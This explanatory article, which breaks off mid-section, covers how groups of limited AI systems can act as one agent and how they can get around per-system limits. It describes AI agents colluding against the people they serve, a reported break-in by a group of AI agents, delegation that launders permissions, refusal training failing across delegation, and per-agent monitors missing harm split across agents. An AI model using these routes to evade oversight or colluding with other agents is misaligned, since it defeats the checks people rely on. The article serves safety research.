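# Collective AI agency: how groups of limited AI systems can act as one agent, and proposals to cap their combined capability

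## Limited AI systems, groups and collective agents

Collective AI agency is the possibility that a group of AI systems behaves as one agent, with abilities or goals that no member has alone. This matters for a common approach to AI safety, which is to limit every system, for example by giving it one narrow job, little memory, or no power to act without a person's approval. Even if these limits keep any single system from being capable or autonomous enough to do serious harm, a thousand such systems might still do it, working side by side or in contact with one another.

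A group's *aggregate capability* is what its systems can do together, as distinct from what its most capable member can do. A thousand systems can usually do more than one, but whether the group also has a goal, and whose goal it is, are separate questions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point to distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker has a great many weak machines each send a little traffic to a website until it stops responding. The attack needs no goal beyond the attacker's own, so a group can be dangerous without being an agent. A group may also pursue a goal steadily but lack the means to make progress towards it.

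### Agents and their limits

An *agent* is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as choosing actions to reach a goal, regardless of what goes on inside it. This definition follows a test by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which List (2021) sets out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. The observer takes the "intentional stance" towards a thing, interpreting it as if it had beliefs and goals, and sees whether this helps to explain and predict what it does. This works for a person or a complex animal, but the laws of physics work better for a volcano or the solar system.

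Today's AI agents combine a language model (a program that produces text by predicting how a text continues) with tools, some form of memory and a loop that connects them. A person states a task, and the model writes a first step, such as a web search or a few lines of code. Ordinary software carries out that step and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes the next step, and the loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit on time or cost. Without the tools and the loop, the same model is a chatbot that stops after each answer. Memory consists mostly of notes that the software saves and gives back to the model later, because the model itself normally retains nothing between runs.

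In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has "functional agency" if it can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relation changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it reacts to the temperature but has no model of outcomes and never alters its rule. Writing in early 2025, they give a language model on its own a modest rating, because it holds correlations between prompts and responses but has no model of what an intervention would cause, and it adapts only to the text in its context. They rate humans highest because people can imagine what would have happened otherwise and revise how they learn. They also argue, more broadly, that a system of fairly simple agents, interacting with one another and with their surroundings, can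 have more functional agency than its parts.

If agency comes in degrees, developers can reduce it. A *limited system* is an AI system that its developers or operators deliberately restrict in skill, autonomy, memory, planning horizon, permissions or compute. A model that only predicts the properties of molecules has a narrow skill. A medical model that lists possible diagnoses and leaves the rest to the doctor has little autonomy. An assistant that retains nothing between conversations has little memory. A recommender that picks the next video by its chance of a click, without accounting for what the viewer will want next month, has a short planning horizon. A coding agent may have few permissions, such as being able to read a project's files and propose changes that a person must approve. A model small enough to run on a phone has little compute, the processing power that limits how large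 a model can be and how long it can work on a problem.

These restrictions are largely independent. The model on the phone might have permission to spend its owner's money, while a very capable model might have no permissions at all. Calling a system "limited" is therefore uninformative unless one says in which respect, and so is claiming that a group has overcome its members' limits. Hammond and colleagues worry in particular that a group might escape its members' narrowness and lack of long-term planning and long-term memory, limitations they consider to make single systems safer.

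### Crowds, coordination, collusion and collective agents

A thousand AI agents might each buy medical supplies for a different hospital. If they never exchange messages or react to one another's orders, they are a crowd, because no agent's choice depends on another's. Their purchases still add up, and if they all run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake on the same day.

*Coordination* occurs when agents adjust their actions to one another's, with good or bad results. The purchasing agents might stagger their orders so that no supplier runs out. *Collusion* is coordination that benefits the colluding agents at the expense of the people they work for or of third parties. If the suppliers also used AI agents to set prices, and those agents stopped undercutting one another, the sellers' side would gain and the hospitals would pay more. A *collective agent* is a group whose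 joint behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as one agent. The thousand purchasing agents would be a collective agent if the best way to predict their orders were to identify a goal of the group as a whole, such as keeping a certain stock of blood bags across the region, and if the predictions stayed accurate when prices changed or somebody switched off fifty of the agents.

Collusion among people is usually secret and intentional, and lawyers and economists call it explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that these criteria apply to AI systems. It may make no sense to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm, existing law may not cover what it does, and two AI systems may exchange information in forms that nobody would recognise as a conversation. Hammond and colleagues therefore use "collusion" for any unwanted cooperation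 between AI systems, including cases where the systems never had a reason to compete.

A *coalition* is a subset of agents that act together because each does better inside the group than outside it. A *swarm* is a large number of AI agents working on shared or linked tasks with little or no central direction. Neither is necessarily a collective agent. Game theorists have detailed models of how coalitions form, but Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that these models leave open whether a coalition, once formed, is a unified agent.

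Termite colonies and firms can both be modelled as single agents. No termite can build a mound alone, and it would be odd to model one termite as having that goal, but the goal predicts the colony's behaviour very well. Economists likewise explain a firm's behaviour by modelling it as one rational actor that maximises profit, and List remarks that a firm may fit that model better than any human does. Hammond and colleagues offer a hypothetical AI example in which a social network uses a set of moderation bots. Each bot only raises engagement or filters out content that users dislike, but together they steadily shift the users' political views.

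Members of a collective agent need not agree or have a leader. Jørgensen and colleagues give the examples of an improvising jazz ensemble and even a market of buyers and sellers with different objectives. List is stricter about what counts as a collective agent. In his view, pedestrians who happen to be on the same street are not an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. Workers on strike are not one either, although they coordinate, share an intention and bring about a joint effect, because the individual workers are still the ones who act. So evidence that a set of AI systems coordinates, even very skilfully, is not enough to establish that the set is an agent.

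### How List and Pettit describe group agency

Much of this vocabulary comes from philosophy. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that churches, states and other organised groups can be agents over and above the individuals who compose them. They say an agent must have representational states, which depict how things are, motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to process both and act on its environment when the environment doesn't match its motivational states. Someone who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen and walks there meets all three conditions. The conditions don't require a brain, so List could later extend the account to robots and software.

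List argues that some groups really are agents, so talk of what a state wants may be more than shorthand for what its ministers want. He reasons that social scientists cannot explain how certain groups behave without treating them as agents, and that when an explanation requires a property, we have provisional reason to think the property is real. The argument applies only to groups whose behavior cannot be explained in any other way.

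A group's views can also differ from its members' views for a formal reason, and the usual illustration is a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Defendant broke it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

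Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the answer to the last one. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think otherwise, because the verdict depends only on their views on the premises. List and Pettit use the term holistic supervenience for this relation, in which the members' attitudes on all the questions together determine the group's attitudes, but their attitudes on a single question need not determine the group's attitude on that question.

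The difficulty is general. Raimo Tuomela's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the theorem behind it, which concerns four demands on any procedure that turns members' judgments into group judgments:

- universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of consistent individual views;
- collective rationality: the group's views come out complete and consistent;
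- anonymity: all members count equally;
- systematicity: the group's view on each question depends only on the members' views on that question, in the same way for every question.

No procedure meets all four conditions, though any three can be met together. List and Pettit prefer to relax systematicity and give some questions priority over others, as the court does with its premises. A group that wants to be consistent therefore has reason to adopt a procedure that will sometimes give it a view most of its members reject.

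Tuomela questions how much independence this gives the group, since its members, or at least some individuals, still choose the procedure. With AI systems, however, a developer may have chosen the procedure, or it may have grown out of the way the systems exchange messages, without anyone choosing it. List and Pettit also treat a joint intention to form a group around a shared goal as the basic way group agents arise. AI safety concerns are mostly about groups that form inadvertently, which is a good reason for Jørgensen and colleagues to set aside shared intentions and judge a group by whether treating it as an agent predicts its behaviour. A behavioural test cannot show whether the systems "meant" to join up, but that may not matter much for safety.

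### The discussion since 2019

The idea that general ability can be spread across many narrow systems has been part of the AI safety debate since January 2019, when Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* at a workshop in Puerto Rico. His book-length report of the same month, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a widening range of services for bounded tasks, with agents as one product among others. Rohin Shah's summary of the report on the forum LessWrong explained that if one service can create new services, the collection can take on any task and is generally intelligent as a whole. A later forum post, *Delegated agents in practice*, objected that services become more agent-like as sellers tailor them to individual users. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*,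 Drexler judged that its abstract model still fitted quite well, though language models had developed in a way he had not anticipated. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), called for a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a February 2025 paper by Hammond and at least forty colleagues, sorts the failures of groups into three kinds, based on what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents share exactly the same goal but choose incompatible actions. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions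 without this training. In *conflict*, agents have different but overlapping goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. The standard example is the exhaustion of a shared resource. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, and it is the only one of the three failures in which the agents themselves do well.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may grow worse, because they stem from the agents' goals, which more capable agents can pursue more effectively. The driving experiment is therefore a poor guide to later systems. It shows that models that drive well individually can drive badly as a pair, but those models were old and could not talk to each other.

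Hammond and colleagues listed collective agency, which they called "emergent agency", among seven risk factors that can lead to the three failures. They acknowledged that the evidence was thin. They knew of simple robots that build large structures without central control, but of no collective agency among advanced AI agents. In May 2026 Jørgensen and colleagues published a mathematical account of when a set of agents counts as one agent. Two months later, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which drew attention to the subject well beyond specialists.

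## Why limiting each system does not limit the group

The objection to relying on limits for single systems concerns what a group can do, and it applies whether or not the group is an agent. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each system, by itself, lacks something it would need to do serious harm.
2. Another system, or something the systems share, can supply what it lacks.
3. The systems can pass results, notes or requests to one another.
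4. Something steers these exchanges towards harm, such as a person, a mistake or a goal of the group.
5. Therefore, a group can do serious harm even if every member stays within its limits.

The conclusion is only that a group *can* do harm. Limits on single systems may still be useful, because a limit that all members share may also hold for the group. For example, if no agent in a company can send messages outside the company, adding more of the same agents won't change that.

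Developers try to limit what each system will do or can do. If they fail, the system is dangerous before it joins any group. But a limit may also hold in the setting where the developer tested it and fail in another. For example, companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes how this training can fail to carry over once one model delegates work to another.

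Something must also steer the exchanges towards harm, but this can be a person with bad intentions or a poorly thought-out instruction. The systems don't need goals of their own, and although they may have incentives to collude without any instruction, the argument doesn't require this. It depends much more on whether a group can supply what its members lack, and on whether developers can keep the members apart.

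### How a group can make up for each limit

Short memory is probably the easiest limit to get around. If an assistant that retains nothing between conversations can write to a file, and the next assistant reads that file before it starts, the two share a memory. A comment in a shared document or a label on a support ticket can also serve as memory, even if nobody intended it to. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of agent security, adds that stored memory, caches of retrieved documents and shared state can hide an attack and let it persist. A harmful instruction can therefore remain in the system after the agent that received it has stopped running.

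A group of narrowly skilled agents can take on broader work by dividing it up. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents can send each task to whichever agent does it best, and break up tasks that none of them can do whole. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to overcome short context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once), specialised training data and a lack of tools. It works only if the task can be divided, each necessary skill is held by some member, and something can combine the results. A thousand models that only predict molecular properties, for example, still can't write an email. Many specialised agents are less narrow than this, however. The paper attributes part of their specialisation to the software around the model, which fits it to one kind of work. The model may still have other skills, and another agent's request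 may draw on them.

Delegation can make up for missing permissions. An agent that isn't allowed to issue refunds can ask one that is. Security engineers call the second agent a "confused deputy" if it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, lists delegation as a risk factor because agents tend to assume that somebody has approved the requests they receive. The risk arises wherever nobody checks that the person in charge wants the request carried out.

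Systems that each plan only an hour ahead can together carry out a month-long project if each leaves the next a note on how far the project has come and what remains. If one member wrote the whole month's plan, the group contains a long-term planner, and the limit has failed in that member. But each system could instead choose its hour's work by a fixed standard, such as whether it brings sales closer to a target, and the group would still make cumulative progress.

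Relays also pass on mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a chain in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A relay can therefore extend the planning horizon and still be too unreliable for a long project.

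Limits on autonomy usually depend on a person approving each action. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can act faster than people can meaningfully review. A reviewer who can judge twenty requests a day offers little protection when agents send two thousand, especially if the requests do damage only in combination.

### What combining capabilities adds

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a simple mathematical model of such combinations. Each system has a set of capabilities, and a list of rules states which capabilities together produce a new one. The *closure* of a set A, written cl(A), contains everything that A makes reachable. To compute it, one starts with A, adds whatever the rules allow, and repeats this until nothing new appears. For two systems with capability sets A and B,

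cl(A ∪ B) ⊇ cl(A) ∪ cl(B).

Two systems working together can always reach at least as much as the sum of what each can reach alone, and they can reach more.

Suppose a clinic has one agent that may read patients' records and another that may send messages outside the clinic. Together, these two permissions make it possible to leak records.

- The records agent alone reaches {read}.
- The messaging agent alone reaches {send}.
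- Together they reach {read, send, leak}.

The leak can happen by accident. A receptionist might ask the messaging agent to tell an employer how long a patient will be off work. The agent might request the patient's file to get the dates right, then include the diagnosis in its message.

The surplus arises only from rules that need two or more ingredients. If every rule had a single ingredient, each new capability would trace back to one starting capability, which one of the systems must have had, so the two sides of the formula would be equal. When rules need several ingredients, the surplus can grow quickly. Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris has twelve capabilities. A system that starts with only the ability to interpret the traveller's request reaches four of them, including that one, and a system that starts with only the ability to look up the traveller's profile reaches no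 others. Together they reach all twelve.

Such rules seem to be common in ordinary work. Spera examined 900 recorded runs of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and found that 42.6% of the runs included a step that needed several ingredients at once. The tasks were harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often combinations are dangerous.

A set of capabilities is *minimally unsafe* if it makes something forbidden reachable, but would not if any one capability were removed. In the clinic, {read, send} is such a set. In the model, a group is unsafe exactly when its members' combined capabilities contain at least one minimally unsafe set. Spera shows that these sets are hard to find in general, but once a developer has listed them, checking a new group against the list is quick.

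Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied how privileges combine for decades. Spera also presents a theorem that capabilities add less and less to what a system can reach as it collects more of them. This theorem looks wrong because, in the clinic example, either starting capability adds one item by itself, while the two together add three. A developer who tests one added capability at a time could therefore underestimate what several will do together.

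The harder practical problem is that nobody has a complete list of rules for a language model. The formula also assumes that the systems share everything, and real systems may not. Treating the connection as another ingredient corrects this, because a leak then requires reading, sending and a channel between the two agents. The clinic could prevent the leak by removing the channel, and both agents could keep doing their jobs.

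### Checking the members and checking the group

If developers certify agents one at a time and let only certified agents work together, they must either allow some dangerous combinations or forbid some safe ones. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove this in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, using agents that send a codeword and agents that do nothing until they receive one. Sender 1 sends the codeword that makes receiver 1 do something dangerous, and sender 2 does the same for receiver 2. Each agent is safe alone. Sender 1 is also safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 with receiver 1, so a list of certified agents that allows all safe pairs must contain all four. But that list also allows the dangerous pair of sender 1 and receiver 1.

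A developer can get around this proof by being more cautious than necessary, for example by certifying only agents that would never take a dangerous action, whatever message they received. This would exclude both receivers, but it wouldn't cover harm that arises from combining pieces of work that are each harmless. Franco and Gershenson show that a monitor assigned to one agent can miss such harm even if it detects every dangerous program perfectly, because it checks only that agent's piece. A monitor that checked everything all the agents do would avoid this problem, but the agents may belong to different companies.

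Checking the whole group at once is also difficult. Franco and Gershenson point out that a group, taken as a whole, is a larger agent, and that its number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of members. Ten agents with a thousand possible states each have up to 10³⁰ joint states. In some groups, each member is simple enough to check completely in a fixed time, but checking the group is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. These are worst cases constructed for a proof. They rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that the groups companies use are unsafe or impossible to check.

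### Which limits hold up better in a group

A limit on every member carries over to the group if the other members cannot supply what is missing. A limit on memory does not carry over, because members can use written text instead, which is easy to copy. A limit on planning horizon does not carry over either, because members can also write down the next step. A limit on skill is more likely to carry over when no member has the missing skill and the task can't be broken into parts that the members can do.

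Permissions can be the most effective limit on a group, provided that something outside the agents enforces them. If a clinic's mail server rejects every message that contains a patient record, the number of agents that helped write the message does not matter. Telling an agent not to send records is much weaker, because the agent has to recognise the record after other agents have summarised or reworded it.

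*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) draws a similar boundary from controlled experiments with groups of language models. If an independent check covers every protected action, a request without valid proof of authorisation fails however it reached the agent. This holds only if, among other conditions, each party controls its own credentials and the checker is trustworthy. If an agent stores its password in a file that others can read, they can copy it and use that agent's permission. A compromised party with genuine authority can also vouch for something false, and the check will accept it. Permissions therefore limit a group's actions more reliably than its reasons for taking them.

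Developers can also limit the connections between agents, though this gives up some of the benefit of having a group. The isolation survey finds that failures across many kinds of agent systems involve a loss of isolation at the interfaces where components pass things to each other. Many benchmarks test only one of these interfaces, while real failures often cross several. For example, if an office blocks messages between its agents but lets them all edit the same calendar, they can still communicate through the calendar.

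### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Their *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that AGI may first arise from a network of specialised systems, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They build on Drexler's picture of AI services and add a concern about what happens if nobody designed the network as a whole.

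In one example, a group of AI agents can produce a financial analysis that no member could produce alone. Agent A receives the task and sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines everything into a summary.

The example shows how skills can add up, but a financial report is only one task, and AGI would have to handle a great many. The example also relies on agent A to divide up the task and judge what to do with the results. A network that can handle any task needs something to do this every time, and an agent with that ability might already be close to general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues think a network might manage without a central organiser, because agents could find one another through directories or buy skills on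 a market. That would spread the organising over many agents, but someone would still have to show that it works across enough kinds of tasks.

They argue that such networks would grow for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models become much cheaper, a specialised model may still cost slightly less. This gives companies a reason to build many specialised agents and software that sends each job to the right one. Common standards help, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. If connecting agents remains costly, the network stays sparse and general abilities arrive later, but if it costs almost nothing, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

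A single model also has the advantage that a company using one capable agent for everything doesn't have to coordinate five. Tomašev and colleagues mention that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours, but single agents have improved since then. METR, a research organisation that measures this, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). This makes it less likely that AGI would need a patchwork to appear, but systems kept limited on purpose could still combine.

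A patchwork AGI might also be hard to notice. A better organising program could suddenly turn a loose network into a general one, or skills might accumulate slowly, with no clear point at which the network becomes general. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks, across many fields, that no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They would still call a network that includes people a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks. For these reasons, they want safeguards for the network as well as for each agent.

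Reid and colleagues repeat the warning in their chapter on open environments, where no single organisation governs all the agents. They say a dangerous "joint capability" could arise from interaction alone, even if no agent has crossed a risk threshold. They take this claim from Tomašev and colleagues, so the chapter isn't independent evidence for it, but it does show that the concern has reached government advisers.

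### Whether non-agentic systems avoid the problem

If limited agents can combine, one option is to stop building agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe three "pillars" of agency: intelligence (including knowledge and reasoning), affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them most, so removing one pillar would prevent most ways of losing control.

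One option is to limit an agent's intelligence by narrowing its knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues accept that this can't entirely eliminate the risks. One reason is that narrow agents with complementary skills could collude. Each already has a goal and a way to act, and a partner can supply the knowledge it lacks, so removing the goals seems safer.

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. One part develops theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Given a question and a possible answer, the system returns the probability that the answer is true. It keeps no state from one question to the next, which they consider important because a system needs persistent state to keep track of a goal. They also limit it to estimating probabilities, so that its ability to act stays limited if the first safeguard fails.

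Such a predictor can still become part of an agent if it is connected to ordinary software. The software stores a goal, such as selling all the tickets for a concert, and queries the predictor for what a capable agent would most probably do next to reach it. The software carries out the most probable answer, records the result, and queries the predictor again with the record included. Because the goal stays in the stored text, the whole loop keeps choosing actions to reach it, although the predictor still only estimates probabilities.

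Under the combination formula, agency is itself a capability that three pillars can produce together. If one component lacks a pillar, the larger system can therefore still get it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, intentionally or not, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and using outside software to carry out the answers.

Unlike narrow agents, predictors that only send one another probabilities have no goals and no way to act unless someone supplies both. A strictly non-agentic design therefore removes the risk that members of the network collude because of goals they already have, but it doesn't stop anyone from building an agent around the predictors. This takes the same kind of software that already turns chatbots into agents, and even that software may be unnecessary if a person asks the predictors for advice every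 day and follows it.

Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the risk of each question or answer and withhold the answer if the risk were too high. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements. A guardrail that assessed each question separately might miss a harmful plan spread over many harmless questions, just as a monitor that watches one agent can miss what the group is doing. To catch such a plan, the guardrail would need the history of the whole loop, including what the surrounding software did with the answers.

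## How to tell whether a group acts as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues express the behavioural definition of a collective agent mathematically. A group meets the definition to the degree that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as one actor rationally pursuing a goal. Almost any past behaviour can be explained as pursuing some goal, so they start from causal models, which specify what would happen if someone intervened.

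### Causal games and best responses

A *causal game* is a diagram of a situation with several decision-makers, in which arrows show what influences what. It contains decisions, chance events and utilities, which are numbers for how well each decision-maker does. In a textbook example, two people choose between the opera and a football match. Both get a utility of 0 if they go to different places. If they both go to the opera, the first person gets 2 and the second gets 1, and these utilities are swapped if they both go to the match.

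Testing for agency requires a second layer in the diagram, which shows each variable's *mechanism*, the rule that determines its value. The mechanism of a decision is a policy, such as "go to the opera with probability 2/3", and the mechanism of a utility is the table of payoffs. Arrows between mechanisms show which policies would change if another mechanism changed. If the opera house doubled its prices, for example, the first person might adopt a different policy. A set of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if nobody could do better by changing only their own. This game has three equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to the match, or each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3.

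Now take one decision-maker and write s for its policy, c for its context (the mechanisms of everything else) and U for a utility function that assigns a number to every outcome. The policy s is a *best response* in context c if no alternative policy s′ has a higher expected utility:

E[U | s, c] ≥ E[U | s′, c] for every s′.

The decision-maker is an agent with goal U if its policy is a best response in every context. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use this standard of rationality, but they also allow others, including approximate ones.

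This definition makes everything an agent. If U assigns 5 to every outcome, all policies are equally good, and even a brick always plays a best response. Treating the brick as an agent with this goal never leads to a false prediction, but only because it leads to no predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one whose policy differs between at least two contexts. A thermostat that turns a device on below 20 degrees doesn't qualify, because it would keep the same rule if someone connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, whereas a person operating the switch would soon reverse the rule.

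This repair is only partial because it still allows the constant goal. A device that changes its policy for any reason, even a fault, counts as a non-trivial agent with that goal. The definition excludes fixed rules, but the observer still has to propose a goal that some possible behaviour would contradict.

### When one agent can stand in for many

*Causal abstraction* is the condition for replacing a detailed model of a group with a simpler one in which the group is a single agent. It requires two translations. The first, τ, turns values in the detailed model into values in the simpler one, for example by adding up the orders of a thousand purchasing agents. The second, ω, does the same for interventions, for example by turning price cuts at forty suppliers into a cut in the average price.

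There are then two ways to predict the effect of a price cut. One can make the cut in the detailed model, work out what all thousand agents do and add up their orders. Or one can translate the cut first and work out what the single agent does. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both ways give the same probabilities for every permitted intervention y, and also when nobody intervenes:

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V\* after ω(y)).

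V stands for the detailed model's variables and V\* for the simple model's. The abstraction is *strong* if every intervention in the simple model also corresponds to at least one in the detailed model.

Members with the same goal can fail this test. In an example by Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, receives 1 if both choose 0, and receives nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because either would lose by switching alone. The single-agent model doesn't allow for this outcome. If each agent instead assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, only 1 and 1 would remain, and the pair would count as one agent. So whether AI systems with the same objective form a collective agent can depend on how they reason about one another.

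### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic systems are a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through rewards. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a version with a single step:

1. The actor picks action 0 or action 1.
2. The action affects a state, which is also 0 or 1. The probability of state 1 is s₀ after action 0 and s₁ after action 1.
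3. The state affects the reward R, which is 1 or 0. The probability of a reward of 1 is r₀ in state 0 and r₁ in state 1.
4. The critic's predictions of the reward are q₀ for action 0 and q₁ for action 1.

The actor's utility is q, the critic's prediction for the chosen action, rather than the reward R. The critic's utility is −(R − q)², which falls as its prediction error grows.

A squared error is smallest on average when the prediction equals the expected value. The critic's best response is therefore to predict the expected reward of each action:

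q₀ = s₀r₁ + (1 − s₀)r₀

q₁ = s₁r₁ + (1 − s₁)r₀

The actor's best response is to pick the action with the higher prediction. Since the predictions equal the expected rewards, this is also the action with the higher expected reward, which a single agent would pick if its utility were the reward.

Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.7, and that the reward arrives with probability 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. Then the predicted probability of reward is q₀ = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for action 0 and q₁ = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for action 1, so the actor picks action 1. If someone swaps the reward probabilities of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor picks action 0. The pair adapts just as a reward-maximiser would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for all values of the four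 probabilities, so the one-agent model is a strong abstraction.

This solves a puzzle that Zachary Kenton and colleagues described in 2023. Under a standard method for inferring incentives from such diagrams, which was designed for single agents, neither the actor nor the critic appears to have an incentive to influence the state, yet together they clearly steer it towards whichever state brings more reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could also draw the system as a single agent, but gave no argument for doing so. The abstraction provides one. A safety review that examined each part's incentives separately could therefore miss an incentive of the whole system.

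The simple model has no critic, so it can't predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic. For example, if someone fixed q₀ at 1 and q₁ at 0, the actor would pick action 0 regardless of the reward, and the pair would no longer behave like a reward-maximiser. Whether a group counts as one agent therefore depends partly on which interventions the observer considers.

### Ruling out a collective agent

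The framework can also show that a group is not a non-trivial agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for any strong abstraction in which no member ever changes its policy in response to its context and the simple model keeps all the information about the members' inputs.

The proof starts with any two contexts the group might face. Because the abstraction is strong, each results from some intervention in the detailed model. The members follow the same policies in both contexts, and the simple model keeps all the information about their inputs, so the group's policy is also the same in both.

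The condition about inputs is necessary because summarizing the inputs can make fixed rules look flexible. For example, suppose a building has a hundred rooms, each with a thermostat that turns on a heater below 18 degrees. If every room is at 19 degrees, no heater is on. If half the rooms are at 15 and half at 23, the average is still 19, but fifty heaters are on. An observer who recorded only the average might think the building's heating policy had changed, even though every thermostat had followed the same rule throughout.

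This result is most useful for groups of simple components. It will rarely apply to language-model agents, which often change their approach when their tools, their instructions or the other agents change. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that similar results could help with AI debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate fails if the two systems collude, and ruling out collusion would require a stronger theorem because debaters respond to each other. A fuller theory of when collective agency emerges is still an open problem.

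### Countries as agents

Real groups will rarely match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group comes to being one. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each of whom votes on their country's pollution. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The number a is the benefit of pollution at home (from cheap industry, say), b determines how quickly this benefit tapers off, and d is the harm from the world total. The experiment lowered a for many citizens by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and recorded how much each country then polluted.

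In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form and its own numbers A, B and D. Such a country would choose

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q,

which means that it pollutes less when the world total is higher. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the countries' preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues then tested its predictions on 500 new examples, under three voting rules. With a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) vote, citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty their best strategy, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. With a median vote, it adopts the middle preference. With a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides. For comparison, they always guessed the pollution level from before the intervention.

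| Voting rule | Average error of the constant guess | Average error with countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The success with VCG was expected, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form the simple model assumes for a country. The median result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. Under a random dictator, the country's goal depends on who is drawn, and a model that gives it one goal does worse than the constant guess. Here, the same citizens can form a fairly good agent or no agent at all, depending on how the group reaches decisions.

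However, the constant guess is a weak baseline. A neural network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done just as well. The experiment therefore shows that the agent model can predict the median vote, but not that the model is necessary. Jørgensen and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and it involved no AI agents.

### Riedl's test on language models

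*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used information theory to test groups of language models. In the main experiment, ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played a guessing game. In each round, every agent named a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know the group's size, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

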